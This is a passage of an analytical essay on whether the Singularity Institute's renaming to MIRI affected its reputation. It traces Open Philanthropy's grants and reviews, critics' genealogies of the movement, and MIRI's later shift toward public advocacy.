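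This matters because experts' silence is good evidence only if they feel free to speak. Suppose, with invented figures, that you start with a 50% estimate that experts have a devastating reply to the institute. If they have one, there is an 80% chance that they will ignore the institute instead of spelling it out, but if they don't, there is only a 20% chance that they will ignore such an important claim. Their silence should then raise your estimate to 80%. But if the subject is so embarrassing that experts without a reply would still have a 70% chance of keeping quiet, their silence should raise it only to 53%.

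The institute's old name did not put Karnofsky off, but it could still have damaged the institute's standing with him by keeping experts quiet. To the extent that it did, he was mistaking their embarrassment for disagreement. But machine-learning researchers were still embarrassed after the institute changed its name, so the word "Singularity" can't have been the only cause.

Karnofsky does not list the new name among his reasons for changing his mind, and he mentions the old one only to say what MIRI used to be called. In October 2013, nine months after the renaming and before the developments that did change his mind, he was still asking whether the institute's technical problems were worth solving and whether it was talking to the right people, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

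### A book without the word

By his account, the most dramatic change followed the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI. On the first page of the first chapter, Bostrom said he was not writing about "exponential growth" or the various notions people called the singularity. Three pages later he complained that the term had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He preferred to write about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence.

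Bostrom gave the kind of growth figures that Kurzweil's admirers like, but he told readers beforehand that he placed little weight on the pattern, and added afterwards that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need to rely on extending curves. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in industrial society. Growth in each stage was therefore roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every nine to 16 days, or "about every two weeks", as Bostrom put it.

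The institute had tried to make the same distinction in its own summary, but its name at the time suggested the opposite, and the summary's notes mentioned Kurzweil.

Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying "without much success", though stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of favorable attention. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", or difficulty in giving AI systems goals that match what people want. Karnofsky's friends told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

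This last observation supports the institute's case. It had been publishing these arguments for more than a decade, so if working AI researchers found them new in 2014, most of them had never looked at them. Some researchers became interested once a different author presented nearly the same argument, which suggests that not being read had hurt the institute.

It does not show how much of that loss was due to the name. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity", but he was also an Oxford professor published by a university press, and Karnofsky thought he wrote more carefully. The institute had also avoided the word for about a year and a half before the book appeared, without getting anything like the same reaction, so dropping it may have helped but was clearly not enough.

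A conference on AI risk, organized by the Future of Life Institute in early 2015, persuaded Karnofsky further. Afterwards the organizers published an open letter on AI safety, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but reports from the conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had been expecting for years did not exist.

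Progress in machine learning weakened Karnofsky's best objection. In 2012 he had argued that people could build AI "tools", which give advice, instead of "agents", which act. By 2016 researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Karnofsky saw that this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected to be able to see how an advanced program reached its answers, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, makes that extremely hard.

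He also credited MIRI with being better run and more clearly focused. This is the only one of his reasons that the institute's leaders could have brought about directly, and they began that work before changing the name.

### Grants with reservations

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research. It had asked the institute for its best work of the previous 18 months and received five papers or results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand what the research was for.

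Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the work as a whole to what a clever graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions. The prediction was correct, but reviewers would have been just as unimpressed if the work was not very good.

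One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received a better review. It was about getting a proof-checking system to reason reliably about systems like itself, and it appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference in Nanjing. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The institute had wanted this kind of recognition when it turned to mathematics in 2013.

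Open Philanthropy considered giving the institute $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave a smaller sum. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own judgment, and partly to recognize how early the institute had written about the alignment problem. It dated this writing to 2001, when the institute was still called the Singularity Institute.

One of Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI concerned its reputation. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", that this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that others were reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas".

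This closely resembles the harm Muehlhauser had blamed on the word "singularity" in 2012. More than three years after the name change, outsiders who had studied the institute closely still saw researchers keeping their distance from it, and attributed this to how the institute's people talked and behaved. The old name might have made things worse, but the new one had evidently acquired its own bad reputation in some places, and changing it again would not have helped.

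The money still grew:

| Date | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains the 2017 increase. A leading machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It was the only result that outside academics could not review in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it skeptical.

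The 2019 sum comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). When MIRI (2020) announced the last grant in the table, it expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years, which implies spending of roughly $7 million a year. In 2011 its income was less than $1 million. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was supposed to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership. By July 2022 the total had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum.

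Little of this growth can be due to the new name. In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy cited one strong review of one result and its director's view of AI risk, which came from a book, a conference and the progress of machine learning. The new name may have made it easier for a respected researcher to write that review, but there is no evidence either way.

### Critics who trace the family tree

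Farrell never mentions the institute in his 2023 essay. He goes from Vinge to Kurzweil and then to Yudkowsky, whom he describes as a self-taught researcher deeply influenced by Vinge. He compares Yudkowsky's followers to medieval philosophers arguing about the nature of angels, and repeats the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds". He thinks these ideas explain why Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, and why some of its staff left to start Anthropic.

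Farrell's history is broadly right, since Yudkowsky did take the word and the event from Vinge. Farrell also complained that the quarrel between the two "cults" was drowning out questions about communities, transparency and power, which would be a fair complaint about priorities even if nobody had used the word "singularity". He wrote that the main event at the British government's AI summit in November 2023 was all about extinction and AI's promise, while other questions got a sideshow called the "AI Fringe".

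In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres described a larger group of related movements, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, that much of their thinking descends from twentieth-century eugenics, and that this thinking explains why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and urge researchers to build AI for well-defined tasks.

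Defenders of these movements, including the left-wing transhumanist James Hughes, call this guilt by association. Hughes had dismissed the singularitarians as a "sect" in 2012, but in 2023 he and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition. A reader of Farrell's essay also objected that mentioning Yudkowsky's lack of schooling and his fan fiction was ad hominem and showed nothing about whether he was right. When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy in 2016, Yudkowsky similarly replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people".

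This reply is correct about the danger. But Gebru and Torres also ask what kind of future these people want and who would benefit from it, and it is reasonable to look at their history to answer that.

The institute also kept its transhumanist roots, and critics who call its views transhumanist are accurately describing what it wrote. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy, which a reader quoted below the post, the institute said that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, for instance by uploading minds into computers, and let "smarter (trans)humans" work out how to make AI safe.

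The genealogy fits the AI companies better than it now fits the institute. Gebru and Torres want to explain the race to build general AI, and by 2024 the institute was campaigning to stop that race. Their recommendations are also similar to the institute's. According to IBTimes UK, Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and have researchers work on specialized uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

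### From mathematicians to the public

The institute chose its 2013 name to suit researchers, but they are no longer its main audience. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this a "major shift in focus". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But he believed ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction, and he hoped governments might agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

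Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly approved, though some doubted the institute could manage it. One asked why it published its views on LessWrong when it needed to convince decision-makers. Another thought it would fail in politics and only discourage people from technical research. A third praised Bourgon's calm manner on a podcast and hoped Yudkowsky would copy it, having found the tone of his *Time* article unprofessional. Like Open Philanthropy in 2016, these readers worried about how the institute's people came across.

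By late 2025 the institute had a communications team and a governance team, according to its appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025). It also still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house, according to a second copy of the appeal. The fundraiser was its first in six years and aimed for $6 million. MIRI later reported receiving $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

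The word "Research" in MIRI's name still describes some of its work. Its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. But MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) is mostly about reaching the public. The institute had started a daily news service about AI, and an article in The Hill had called on the American government to lead a global halt. Soares had taken part in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who said at the end that he supported a treaty banning superintelligence.

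Much of this attention followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Exame called it one of the publishing phenomena of the year, and by June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. Soares told the magazine that people should read the title as common sense, like a warning that everyone will die if a bus goes over a cliff. He said a tree might catch the bus, but the passengers should stop it before they argue about the exact odds.

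Ben Goertzel, who had worked with Yudkowsky in the early days, rejected the institute's argument both before and after the renaming, so his objection was not to the name. In 2010 he wrote "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", and he called his similar response to the book "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira's interview with him, lists both essays. In it, Goertzel argues that a superintelligence may well come to hold compassionate values by itself, but he admits that he has tried to convince himself of this and hasn't quite managed it.

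### "Singularity" in 2025 and 2026

While the institute avoided the word "Singularity", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay in June 2025 called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, has also used the word.

Altman combined the three meanings that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007. He used Vinge's image of an event horizon, described technological progress as a single smooth exponential curve, which is Kurzweil's idea, and called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which is Good's. Probably few people concluded from this that OpenAI was a fringe organization, because hundreds of millions were already using its products.

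The word seems to hurt a speaker's reputation less when the public has other evidence about them. In 2012 the Singularity Institute had little to show strangers except its name and its arguments, so the name mattered a lot. Goertzel can lead an organization called SingularityNET for a different reason, which is presumably that his supporters like the word. The same was true of the Singularity Institute's first supporters, but the institute had trouble reaching the next group of people.

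Governments and companies now more often use Bostrom's preferred term, "superintelligence". In 2026 the White House issued an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Shapira links to in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. Shapira calls "super intelligence" a newly rebranded field and says that the web address superintelligence.com has become extremely valuable. The Singularity Institute gave up its own address, singularity.org, in the 2012 sale.

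In late 2026 MIRI wrote that it had been warning about extinction from superintelligence "for over two decades", a claim that depends on counting its years under the old name. Some outsiders still use that name as a credential. In *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, Shapira introduces Vassar as the "Ex-President of the Singularity Institute", about fourteen years after he left.

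The word "Singularity" would probably still hurt the institute in an ordinary news story. IBTimes UK reported in October 2026 that Soares had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, because he thinks AI will more likely than not cause human extinction within ten years. The article treats this as a personal assessment of risk and introduces him as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that suggests expertise in such assessments. Before the renaming, people who said that the Singularity was their retirement plan had embarrassed some of the institute's supporters. If Soares had been president of the Singularity Institute, a headline writer would probably have used that joke.
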